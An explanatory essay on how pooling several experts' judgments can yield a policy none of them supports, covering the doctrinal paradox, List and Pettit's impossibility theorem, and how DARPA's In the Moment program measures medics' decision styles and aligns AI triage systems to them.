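# Can Averaging Many Experts' Decision Styles Yield a Policy None of Them Endorses?

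## What it means for a pooled policy to have no supporter

Aggregation, or pooling, means turning the judgments, preferences or habits of several people into one decision or decision rule. Committees do it by voting, forecasters by averaging, and AI developers by training a single system on the choices of many people. Pooling can produce a decision that every contributor rejects, or a set of decisions that no consistent person could hold, even though the hope is that it will keep what the contributors agree on and even out the rest.

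Suppose that three medics at a field hospital must decide whether to evacuate a casualty by helicopter. They agree on the rule: the casualty goes if, and only if, three conditions all hold. The wound must need surgery that the field hospital cannot provide, the casualty must be fit to survive the flight, and the landing site must be safe enough for the crew. The medics judge the case like this:

| | Needs surgery elsewhere? | Would survive the flight? | Landing site safe enough? | Evacuate? |
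|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medic B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Medic C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three medics would keep the casualty where he is, and none of them has made a mistake in reasoning. Yet each condition passes by two votes to one, and the medics' own rule is that a casualty who meets all three conditions is evacuated by helicopter. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, describes the same voting pattern among three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. An officer who asks the medics only for their verdicts will keep the casualty where he is, but one who asks for their view of each condition and then applies their rule will evacuate him, which none of them wants. Both officers can claim to have followed the medics, so it is unclear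 what the medics have decided as a team.

### Policies, decision styles and targets

This puzzle predates plans to automate triage, but those plans make it a practical one. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a program called In the Moment to measure how well algorithms align with trusted human decision-makers. The agency noted that combat and triage often offer no single right answer, so two experienced leaders may choose differently in the same scenario. DARPA now says researchers will align algorithms with groups or individuals, then test in virtual reality whether people will delegate decisions to the algorithms. Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, has worked with DARPA on what it would take for medics to delegate high-stakes decisions on the battlefield.

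McVay, de Visser and colleagues, who work on the program, describe the goal as AI "beyond competence". Competence alone does not settle these cases, because equally competent people decide them differently. These people differ in decision style, the stable tendencies beyond skill and knowledge that shape how a person decides hard cases. An attribute is one measured dimension of a style, such as risk aversion or the priority a medic gives to her own unit.

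A machine that acts on its own needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every case that may arise, including cases nobody discussed beforehand. To get one policy from several people, the machine's designers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's judgments, preferences or policies into one. Dietrich and List (2026) use the term broadly in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Their examples include taking the most common answer, the average or the median, and dictatorship, in which one fixed person's answer always prevails.

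The designers also have to choose whether to fit the machine to a person, an average or a distribution. If seven medics in ten would evacuate a certain casualty, a machine that matches the majority evacuates every time, while a machine that matches the distribution evacuates about seven times in ten. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), human respondents considered 14 scenarios in which two patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and family dependents, needed the same kidney. The respondents' answers varied, and the paper warns that a language model that consistently returns one dominant answer hides reasonable disagreement.

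### Four ways to have no supporter

The complaint that "none of them endorses it" is ambiguous. It can mean that the pooled policy is a compromise, that it violates unanimity, that it is incoherent, or that its pattern of decisions across many cases matches no expert's. Some of these are much more worrying than others.

A compromise is a pooled choice that is nobody's first choice but that members may still accept. One medic would give the last two units of blood to a soldier, another would give both to a civilian, and they settle on one unit each. Wendt, in *Compromise, Peace and Public Justification* (2016), defines a compromise as an arrangement that the parties agree to but regard as second-best. Zanetti (2011) points out that each party keeps its own judgment and backs the middle course only because the other side persists and a decision cannot wait, as in triage. Compromise is not wrong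 in itself, and groups could hardly function without it.

Averaging produces a middle course, but it does not produce agreement on that course. Suppose two medics have two units of blood to divide between their patients, and one unit is too little to save either patient. Splitting the blood is then no longer a compromise, because both patients would die and each medic would rather see the other's patient receive both units.

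A pooled policy has no supporter when it makes a decision that goes against what every member would decide. This is a unanimity violation, which economists call a failure of Pareto optimality. For example, the policy might send a casualty away by helicopter when all three medics would have kept the casualty. When there are more than two options, a violation requires an alternative that every member prefers to the chosen one. It is not enough that no member ranked the chosen option first, because every compromise would then count as a violation.

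The presumption against such decisions is strong, though not everyone thinks it absolute. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that agreement carries no weight when people reach it for conflicting reasons. Mongin imagines a poor country whose inhabitants all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin concludes that their shared wish gives an outside funder no reason either to build or to refuse. The three medics' refusals are somewhat similar, since each rests on a ground that the other two medics reject. A unanimity violation is therefore a fault unless whoever wants to override the agreement can show why it carries no weight.

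A set of pooled judgments or choices is incoherent if no single consistent decision-maker could hold all of it. For instance, a majority of three medics may hold that anyone with a severed artery goes to surgery first, a majority may find that a particular casualty has a severed artery, and a majority may say that he does not go first. Each medic can still be consistent if one accepts both the rule and the finding and puts him first, one rejects the rule, and one denies that the artery is severed.

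Numerical estimates can become inconsistent in the same way. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate output per worker, the number of workers and total output for a national economy. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. But the median estimates are 106 thousand euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, and the first two multiply to 2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, by a smaller margin. A group can also become inconsistent without voting on reasons. Pettit notes that a group that decides one question after another by majority will eventually face a question that its earlier decisions have already settled, and its members may then vote the other way.

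Incoherence is a fault in itself in a policy that a machine is to follow, because contradictory instructions give no usable guidance for the next case. Among people it can be harmless. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three friends choosing a restaurant. Two think food quality should decide, and two think the rib place has the better food. Yet two want to eat at the bistro, one of them because it is around the corner. These majority views are inconsistent, but nobody has any reason to care, and the friends should go to the bistro. They don't have to explain to anyone how their reasons fit together, whereas a hospital that refuses someone an operation generally does.

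The remaining possibility is a pattern across many cases that no member holds, even though some members support each decision. Suppose three medics would each transfuse freely for two kinds of wound and ration blood for the third, but each rations a different kind. If they vote case by case, they give blood freely for all three kinds and run out. Two medics supported each transfusion, but none would have chosen the overall pattern. The pattern is coherent, since a medic with more blood in store might sensibly adopt it, so checking for contradictions would not reveal the problem.

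Legal philosophers have debated whether a similar pattern in law is a fault in itself. Ronald Dworkin asked why a parliament divided over abortion should not ban it for women born in even years and allow it for those born in odd ones. Each side would get part of what it wants, yet almost everyone recoils. Dworkin's answer, as Crowe explains in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity* (2007), is that such a state must justify one part of its law with principles it must reject to justify the rest, and that this is bad in its own right. Crowe disagrees about the source of the trouble, arguing that people expect the law to serve a particular set of basic principles and that coherence matters as a means to that. Someone who drafts a policy statement from a party's platform, for example, has to keep the statement coherent because the platform requires it. If the party's leaders had asked only for whatever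 was expedient, that reason for coherence would be gone.

Crowe's view seems more useful for triage. A hospital might treat the worst wounded first one day and those most likely to live first the next. This is tolerable if the hospital has promised only that each school of thought gets its turn, but not if it has promised every casualty the same treatment for the same wound. The pattern of decisions that empties the blood store is intolerable whatever the hospital has promised, because it defeats an aim that all three medics share.

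### Disagreement over facts and over values

How much weight the members' views deserve depends on what they disagree about. If one medic believes that a casualty is bleeding internally and another denies it, one of them is mistaken, and a scan may show which. In such cases the pooled judgment is right or wrong whatever the members believe, so accuracy is the natural measure of an aggregation rule.

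Overruling everybody can even be correct. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and only a few white ones. Two people who know the proportions each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn between them is more likely to be even (none or two) or odd. Both answer odd. Only a person who drew a white ball would give that answer, because the other person's ball was probably black. The observer therefore concludes that both drew white and that the number is even. The two would have reached the same conclusion if they had told each other what they drew. The observer is justified in overriding their unanimous opinion because the observer can combine private evidence that neither of them had in full.

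Disagreement over values, by contrast, can persist even when both sides have the same facts. *ALIGN* (2025) uses prompts to steer language models toward chosen attributes. In one demonstration, a model must decide whether to first treat an injured thief or the injured person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. The model steered toward a high regard for moral desert treated the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit". Both versions had the same facts, so a medic could not use a scan to decide which one to follow. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. As Oxford University Press summarizes the consequence, even perfect agreement over the facts may leave an ethical dispute unresolved.

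Philosophers disagree about whether anyone in such a dispute is mistaken, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes. Moral realists believe there are objective moral truths, so two people who contradict each other about what is right cannot both be correct. Others regard the dispute as a clash of desires or other attitudes, and some relativists defend the idea of faultless disagreement, in which neither side is mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager instead distinguish preferences, over which each person has the final say, from judgments, which are right or wrong by some outside standard, and they count value judgments as judgments. A designer of aggregation rules can leave most of this open. Even if one set of values is correct, there is no agreed way to check which one, so the designer cannot use accuracy as the measure, as was possible for internal bleeding.

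In practice the two kinds of disagreement are mixed. The encyclopedia notes that people often take opposite sides on the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Conversely, a question that looks factual can depend on values. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit 2001), workers judge whether the risk of electrocution is above "some tolerable threshold". The size of the risk is a fact, but how much risk is tolerable is at least partly a value judgment. The same is true of whether a landing site is "safe enough", so two medics who give opposite answers may agree exactly on the odds of enemy fire.

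### The raw material of pooling

An aggregation rule has to work on something, and the same medics can supply it in quite different forms.

| What the rule combines | What each medic supplies | One way to combine it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | A final answer: evacuate or keep | Take a majority vote |
| Reasons | An answer on each condition | Vote on each condition, then apply the shared rule |
| Numerical settings | A number in a decision rule, such as the highest acceptable risk to a helicopter crew | Take the average or the median |
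| Beliefs and values | Probabilities for the outcomes and, separately, a worth for each outcome | Average each, then choose the option with the best expected result |
| Recorded choices | A log of past decisions | Train one model on all the logs |
| Actions over time | The successive steps of a treatment | Copy the most common next step at each stage |

Writers on the subject often call each reason to be judged a "premise" and the decision that follows from them together a "conclusion". The medics' table has three premises and one conclusion.

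Dietrich and List point out that averaging requires a proper numerical scale, while a median requires only an order from low to high. Suppose three medics assess the same casualty, and one says "immediate", one "delayed" and one "minor". The median is "delayed", but there is no average unless someone assigns numbers to the labels, and different numbers could give a different result.

Some forms also leave out information that others contain. A log of past decisions records that Medic A kept a casualty on the ground, but not whether she doubted the need for surgery or feared for the crew, and those two reasons would lead her to different decisions about the next casualty. Actions over time also depend on one another. A medic who gives a sedative before a flight may be counting on a second drug ten minutes later. If a machine copies the sedative from her and the next step from a colleague,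 it carries out a treatment that neither planned.

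## How a person's decision style is measured and given to a machine

The research teams on DARPA's In the Moment program measure a medic's decision style by choosing a few attributes, presenting the medic with hard cases, and turning the answers into a profile. They then steer an AI decision-maker toward that profile. This process involves averaging at several points, even when the aim is to copy one person.

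### Choosing attributes and writing probes

McVay, de Visser and colleagues assess four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how much a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation. Affiliation focus is how strongly she favours patients with ties to her own unit. Personal safety is the weight she gives to her own safety when there is danger. Search or stay is her readiness to look for more casualties instead of treating the ones she has.

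Earlier rounds used other lists of attributes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, focus on two, volume of life and quality of life. A medic who is high on volume of life may treat several moderately injured people before one severely injured person if that saves more lives, while a medic who is low on it uses scarce supplies on the most severely injured patient. Quality of life is the priority a medic gives to patients who are expected to function well afterwards. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used six attributes, including risk aversion, fairness and a preference for following protocol.

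In its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, DARPA told would-be contractors in 2025 that there was no fixed set of attributes and that the research was supposed to find ones that generalize and predict trust. The choice of attributes matters because a profile can show only the disagreements that its attributes cover. Two medics who differ only in whether they put children first will get identical profiles if no attribute concerns age.

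Researchers measure a person's attributes with probes, which are decisions they put to a human or an algorithm. One of Cohn and colleagues' probes for the attribute "volume of life" shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA wanted mostly multiple-choice probes and at most hundreds of questions for a whole domain. It hoped service members could one day answer such probes in the field, as the last step before accepting a machine.

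Each option then needs a score on the attribute. In Hu and colleagues' set of 62 triage scenarios, the scientist who wrote each scenario labelled its options high or low, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A medic's choice receives that label even if the medic made it for a reason the writer had not considered.

Scoring can also hide disagreement among the people who supply the labels. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) took chatbot answers to moral questions and combined three crowd workers' annotations of each. On loyalty, for example, an answer got +1 from each worker who annotated it as upholding a loyalty principle, −1 from each who annotated it as going against one, and 0 if loyalty did not come up, and the team added the three numbers. An answer with one vote each way and one zero therefore gets the same score as an answer that nobody thought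 involved loyalty. Adams and colleagues count this cancelling as an improvement, and it is one if the workers made slips. But if they disagree about what loyalty requires, the score removes the kind of difference that the machine is supposed to reflect.

### Turning answers into a profile

The simplest profile is a single number per attribute, the average of a person's scores. Cohn and colleagues instead give each attribute a probability distribution, which shows how often the person decides at each level. They build it with a kernel density estimate, a way of drawing a smooth curve from a few observations. The method places a small bump on every score and adds the bumps up:

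$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the person's $n$ scores, $K$ is the shape of the bump (usually a bell curve) and $h$ is its width.

Suppose a medic answers six probes on volume of life and scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Perhaps she saves the greatest number when the casualties are strangers but prioritizes the worst case when she knows the patient. Her average is 0.5, though she never scored 0.5 on any probe. With a bump width of 0.1, the curve has two humps and is more than seven times as high at 0.2 as at 0.5. With a width of 0.3, the humps merge into one that peaks at 0.5. Too much smoothing therefore represents her as a medic who usually decides near 0.5, which is the error that using a distribution was supposed to avoid.

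Answers to more probes would allow narrower bumps. Preliminary analyses by Cohn and colleagues suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. Their first structured trial used about 12 per attribute, which they judged too few for a detailed curve, and the next study cut each scenario to six probes.

To get more out of so few answers, the team used a calibration population, a larger group that had completed both simple trade-off tasks and realistic scenarios. From this group's answers, the team estimated how likely people at each level of an attribute are to make each choice. Suppose 80 percent of people who are high on volume of life treat the three moderate casualties first, compared with 30 percent of those who are low on it. The chance that a new medic makes that choice on two such probes is then 0.64 if she is high and 0.09 if she is low, so this pair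 of answers is about seven times as likely from a medic who is high.

Cohn and colleagues prefer this to fixed expert scores, which can build in the experts' bias, and their recalculated profiles also predicted trust better. But the method makes each person's profile depend on other people. If most of the calibration population treated the three moderate casualties first to save the most lives, a medic who does so because they are nearest will appear to have the same motive. Even a machine fitted to one person may therefore reflect some of the population's habits.

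### Comparing two profiles

The AI decision-maker answers the same probes and gets a profile of its own. Cohn and colleagues compare the two with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from an equal mixture of both. For profiles $P$ and $Q$ with mixture $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$,

$$JSD(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

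where $i$ runs over the levels of the attribute and a level with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

If we sort the answers of the medic above into three levels, half are low and half are high. The table compares her with two machines, scoring low as 0, middle as 0.5 and high as 1.

| | Low | Middle | High | Average | Divergence from the medic |
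|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Machine A | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Machine B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

For Machine A, the mixture is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Every nonzero probability for the medic or the machine is twice the mixture's, and the base-2 logarithm of two is 1, so each sum equals 1 and the divergence is 1. Subtracting the divergence from one gives an alignment score. Machine A scores 0 because it never decides as the medic does, even though its average matches hers exactly. Machine B scores 0.95 because its decisions are very close to hers, despite its wrong average.

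The measure ignores how far apart the levels are. If a medic always decides at the low level, a machine that always decides at the middle level and one that always decides at the high level both get the worst possible result. Smooth curves reduce this problem a little, because neighbouring bumps overlap.

Cohn and colleagues compared single-number targets with distributions in a small internal test on three other attributes. With single numbers, alignment scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for machine decisions the team had written to be ideally aligned. Distributions spread the scores out and captured finer differences, and the program used them from then on.

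The low scores for ideal decisions are the more convincing part of this result. They may be low because the two-sided medic's own decisions are always well away from her average, so a machine that copies her perfectly is too. The wider spread is weaker evidence, since a noisy score also varies a lot, and in the program's next trial the distribution-based scores did not significantly predict trust.

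The same tools can describe a group. DARPA originally planned to map a small pool of trusted experts, perhaps three to five, onto an "attribute space" with one dimension per attribute. A machine would score well if it landed where the experts clustered and badly if it landed in the thin tails of their distribution. The agency left it to bidders to explain how they would handle a distribution with several peaks, which experts who disagree are likely to produce.

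In the first phase, DARPA asked only that a machine match the largest cluster of experts. In the second, it asked that the machine match a single person. Matching a cluster keeps the machine from adopting a style between clusters that no expert holds, but it can still leave out most of the experts. If four medics in ten share one style and the rest split evenly between two others, the machine follows a style that six of the ten don't share.

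### Steering the machine

One way to give a language model a profile is to describe it in the prompt. Hu and colleagues wrote prompts that defined an attribute and explained how a person high or low on it behaves. They asked the model each question ten times, five with the prompt for the target and five with the prompt for its opposite. Choosing an option under the target prompt raised its score, and choosing it under the opposite prompt lowered it. An option that the model picks regardless of the prompt therefore scores zero.

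The best model tested, a version of Meta's Llama 2, chose the option that fitted the target about half the time without steering. The prompt alone raised this to between 76 and 80 percent, and repeating the questions raised it to between 83 and 86 percent. Another model, Falcon, hardly responded to steering. The scenarios were fairly easy in one respect, because their writers had tried to make it obvious which option went with which attribute.

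Prompts work less well when the target has many parts. Adams and colleagues tested small models on a benchmark with five attributes of written answers, such as correctness and verbosity. When the target specified all five, prompting did no better than chance. In their alternative, the language model only scores each option on each attribute, and a program then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option nearest the target. Suppose the target is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. An option that scores 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.41 away, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.32 away, so the program picks the second.

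With a larger Llama model, this method chose the right one of two answers 68 percent of the time, against 57 percent for prompting. The gain was small on the moral questions, at 59 percent against 55.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, where Adams and Hu work, describes using the scoring method for triage. For the program's second phase, which adds cybersecurity, Kitware has added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to the case. Without this step, an option could lose because it misses the target on an attribute that is irrelevant to the decision.

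The program's other kind of AI decision-maker retrieves past cases. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, rebuilt a system that Molineaux and colleagues had designed for combat triage. The system stores past decisions, each with an analysis of its likely results and the attribute level it expressed. For a new case, it lists the possible decisions, finds the stored cases most similar to each, and estimates each decision's attribute level as a weighted average of the levels in those cases. It then chooses the decision whose estimated level is nearest the target.

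Mainali and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 insurance questions for three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. It matched them about as well as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did with Hu and colleagues' prompts. It did slightly better for the person in the middle, perhaps because a moderate position is harder to describe in a prompt than an extreme one.

### Why a list of averages may describe nobody

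A profile with several attributes can go wrong even when every attribute in it is right. Imagine ten medics. Five are high on both affiliation focus and personal safety, and five are low on both. A machine that reproduces each attribute's spread separately will be high half the time on affiliation focus and, independently, high half the time on personal safety. The combinations then look like this:

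| Affiliation focus | Personal safety | Share of medics | Share of the machine's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 50% | 25% |
| High | Low | 0% | 25% |
| Low | High | 0% | 25% |
| Low | Low | 50% | 25% |

The machine decides half of its cases in a style that no medic has. Yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence is exactly 0 on each attribute taken alone, and the fault appears only across the four combinations of attributes, where the divergence is 0.31. Statisticians call the distribution of each attribute a marginal distribution and the distribution over combinations the joint distribution. Many joint distributions share the same marginals, so the marginals alone are not enough to identify the real one.

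DARPA designed its attribute space to represent attributes jointly. Cohn and colleagues instead represent a person's style as a separate distribution for each attribute, which loses the links between them. McVay and colleagues tested some targets that avoid this problem because the values for all four attributes came from the same real participant. They also tested synthetic pairs of values, which may not occur together in any real person.

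Averages lose even more information. The ten medics average one half on both attributes, but none of them is close to that. The best-known demonstration comes from the US Air Force, where Gilbert Daniels examined the body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Daniels chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as roughly average on one if he was within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean, a range that covered roughly the middle 25 to 30 percent of men on most measurements. He then went through the measurements one by one, keeping only the men who had been roughly average on every one so far.

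| Measurement | Near average on this one alone | Near average on all so far |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 |
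| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 |

Body measurements are somewhat correlated, which slowed the elimination but did not stop it. Daniels's figures imply that about 82 men would have remained after three measurements if the measurements were unrelated, but 143 remained.

Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise on newer data with a slightly wider band around the average. Three of 6,068 people in a military survey and none of 2,391 in a civilian survey were near average on all ten measurements. Such people can exist, but they are far too rare to design for.

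Medics are probably more likely to be near average on all four decision attributes than people are on ten body measurements, because there are fewer attributes and they may be more closely linked. Still, if 30 percent of medics are near average on each attribute and the attributes are unrelated, fewer than one medic in a hundred is near average on all four. A pool of five experts would have about a 4 percent chance of including one. The average may still be an acceptable target, just as a jacket cut to average measurements may fit many people tolerably. How much harm averaging does depends on how the machine's decision rule uses the numbers.

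### What a matching profile leaves open

Cohn and colleagues assume that a person's attributes are stable and only their expression changes. In their example, a medic who is high on volume of life first treats the casualties with the best odds, then turns to the most critical once enough people are safe. They count this as one constant value. They may well be right, but the assumption makes it hard to tell a stable attribute from an unstable one, because almost any shift in behaviour can count as a new expression of the same value.

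DARPA's call was more cautious, allowing that attributes may change across scenarios and requiring a machine to show them in the same contexts as the humans. Some evidence suggests that attributes carry over between settings. McVay and colleagues found that medics' answers to the probes predicted the order in which they treated casualties, and whom they evacuated, in a much freer virtual-reality exercise. Cohn and colleagues list as future work the question of whether a medic's profile would look the same after a year or a hard deployment.

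A distribution also doesn't record which case each answer came from. Suppose there are equally many probes about soldiers and civilians. One medic scores 0.2 on every soldier probe and 0.8 on every civilian probe, and another does the reverse. Their profiles are identical and their divergence is 0, though they disagree about every patient. A machine could therefore match a medic's profile perfectly and still disagree with her about every patient.

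Even if the machine agreed with the medic on every case, that would not show that it decides for the medic's reasons. In one domain that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) covers, language models were similarly accurate in their final answers but differed widely in how well they followed the organization's own way of deciding. An evaluator who looked only at the answers could not have told which values each model was applying.

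## Voting on reasons and voting on decisions

The three medics in the helicopter case would all keep the casualty on the ground, but if they voted on each of their three conditions separately, they would evacuate him. Legal scholars first studied this pattern in appeal courts, where several judges decide a case together.

### From appeal courts to groups in general

Theories of judging used to describe a judge who decides alone. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, asked what changes when judges sit as a panel. They concluded that if each judge decides consistently from case to case, the court will too. Coherence is harder to achieve, because it also depends on how much the judges agree about what makes a body of law coherent. The problem they found became known as the doctrinal paradox.

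In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on the two legal questions and use the answers to determine liability.

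The US Supreme Court faced a real case of this kind in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). As the website PoliSciData recounts, Oreste Fulminante confessed in prison to murdering his stepdaughter after a fellow inmate, who was secretly an FBI informant, offered him protection. The Court had to decide whether the confession was coerced, whether a court may ever excuse the use of a coerced confession as harmless, and whether its use was harmless in this case. Five of the nine justices found the confession coerced. A different five held that a court may excuse such an error if it made no difference to the conviction, and yet another five found that this error was not harmless. Fulminante therefore got a new trial, though only four justices held views that led to one. The fifth vote on the last question came from Anthony Kennedy, who did not think the confession was coerced but accepted his colleagues'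 finding that it was. If Kennedy had voted for the result his own views supported, the conviction would have stood.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) treat the paradox, which they call the discursive dilemma, as a problem for any group that has to justify what it does, such as a promotions committee, a trust bound by its founder's instructions or a political party with a programme. A group can follow its majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

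### How every reason can pass when nobody supports the result

In the contract case, at least one judge agrees that the defendant is liable. None of the three medics, however, would evacuate, because a different pair of them supports each condition and no medic supports all three.

A unanimity violation of this kind is possible with three conditions but not with two. A medic who opposes the flight must reject at least one condition, so with three conditions she casts at most two yes votes. Three such medics cast at most six, exactly the number needed for majorities on all three conditions. With two conditions, they would cast at most three yes votes and would need four. The violation can arise more easily as a decision rule lists more conditions.

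A higher threshold also prevents it. If each of three conditions needs more than two thirds of the votes to pass, fewer than a third of the medics can reject any condition that passes. So if all three pass, at least one medic must accept all of them. But in a team of three, more than two thirds means every medic, so one medic's doubt would leave a condition undecided.

How often the problem arises depends on how the members' judgments are related. Suppose each of the three medics has a 70 percent chance of accepting each condition, independently of the other medics and conditions. The two ways of voting then give different results in about 21 percent of cases, but the vote on conditions approves a flight that all three medics oppose in only about 2 percent. As the group grows, different results become more common, while unanimous opposition becomes very unlikely. *The Discursive Dilemma and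 Public Reason* (List, 2006) shows that a large group is almost certain to get different results from the two procedures if the chance of accepting each of three conditions is between 50 and 79 percent. With 25 medics and the same 70 percent chance, the probability that they all oppose the flight because none of them accepts all three conditions is less than 1 in 10,000.

These figures are based on the assumption that a medic's doubts are random, but decision styles make them systematic. If A is always strict about the need for surgery, B about fitness to fly and C about landing sites, the same pattern will recur with every borderline casualty. Adding more medics like A, B and C in equal numbers would not help, because each condition would still pass by two to one and everyone would still oppose the flight.

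List estimates how often the two procedures disagree when a large group votes on two conditions. They disagree 25 percent of the time if every combination of individual judgments is equally likely, and 12.5 percent if every possible distribution of opinion in the group is equally likely. On the same assumptions, majority cycles among three candidates, the best-known voting paradox, occur about 9 and 7 percent of the time, respectively. Neither assumption describes a real group. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a study of the US Supreme Court, cites a search by Hitt that found 146 dilemmas in the Court's cases from 1946 to 2010, or slightly more than two a year.

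Elections can produce the same pattern. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, imagine three people who each vote for a president, a senator and a representative. Each picks a Republican for a different office and Democrats for the other two. Democrats win all three offices by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats. If "Democrat" means yes and "Republican" means no, these votes match the medics' votes on the three conditions.

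Brams and colleagues also examined the ballots that about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County cast on 28 propositions in 1990. No voter had chosen the winning combination, though this is less surprising given that there were more than 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence. Majorities of those voting on each issue approved two and rejected the third, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of voters chose. About 26 percent voted for all three, and 25 percent voted against all three.

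A combination that nobody voted for may still be a reasonable compromise. Brams and colleagues prove that voting office by office elects the combination that matches the ballots on the most offices in total. The three Democrats match every voter's choices for two of the three offices, while each voter's ballot matches each of the other two on only one. The medics' case is worse because of their rule for combining the answers. A voter who gets two of her three candidates has most of what she wanted, but a medic who agrees with the majority on two of the three conditions gets a flight she opposes.

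### Why no other voting rule solves it

List and Pettit asked whether the fault lies with majority voting in particular. They assume that each member's judgments are complete, which means that for every proposition the member accepts either it or its negation. The judgments are also consistent, so the member never accepts both, and deductively closed, so the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions she accepts. The group's judgments must have these properties too. List and Pettit then require three things of the aggregation rule:

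- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that such members could hold.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They prove that no rule meets all these demands if two or more people judge two propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation.

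The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the rule must treat equally popular propositions alike. Suppose one of three members accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but the group has rejected P.

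For larger odd groups, one can add pairs of members, one accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support stays equal. In an even group, half the members may accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation. The rule must then accept both propositions or neither, and either result breaks the requirements.

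The argument applies equally to majority rule, a two-thirds rule, unanimity, and unusual rules such as accepting whatever an even number of members support. Systematicity is the most demanding condition, since a group may have good reasons to decide different questions in different ways. But List reports a similar impossibility even when the rule can differ between propositions, provided that the propositions have richer logical links and the group must accept whatever all its members accept.

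### The same problem with numbers

Dietrich and List extend the problem from yes-or-no judgments to estimates. The table below gives the figures for their three experts on a national economy. GDP is total output, and the last column is the product of the first two figures in each row.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | First two figures multiplied |
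|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

The averages would agree if the third quantity were a sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A product has an extra term:

$$\overline{xy}=\bar{x}\,\bar{y}+\operatorname{cov}(x,y)$$

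A bar marks an average over the experts. The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}(x,y)$, is the average product of each expert's deviations from the mean of $x$ and the mean of $y$. In this panel it is negative, about −74, because the expert who expects the most workers also expects the least from each. This covariance accounts for the whole gap between 3,090 and 3,016.

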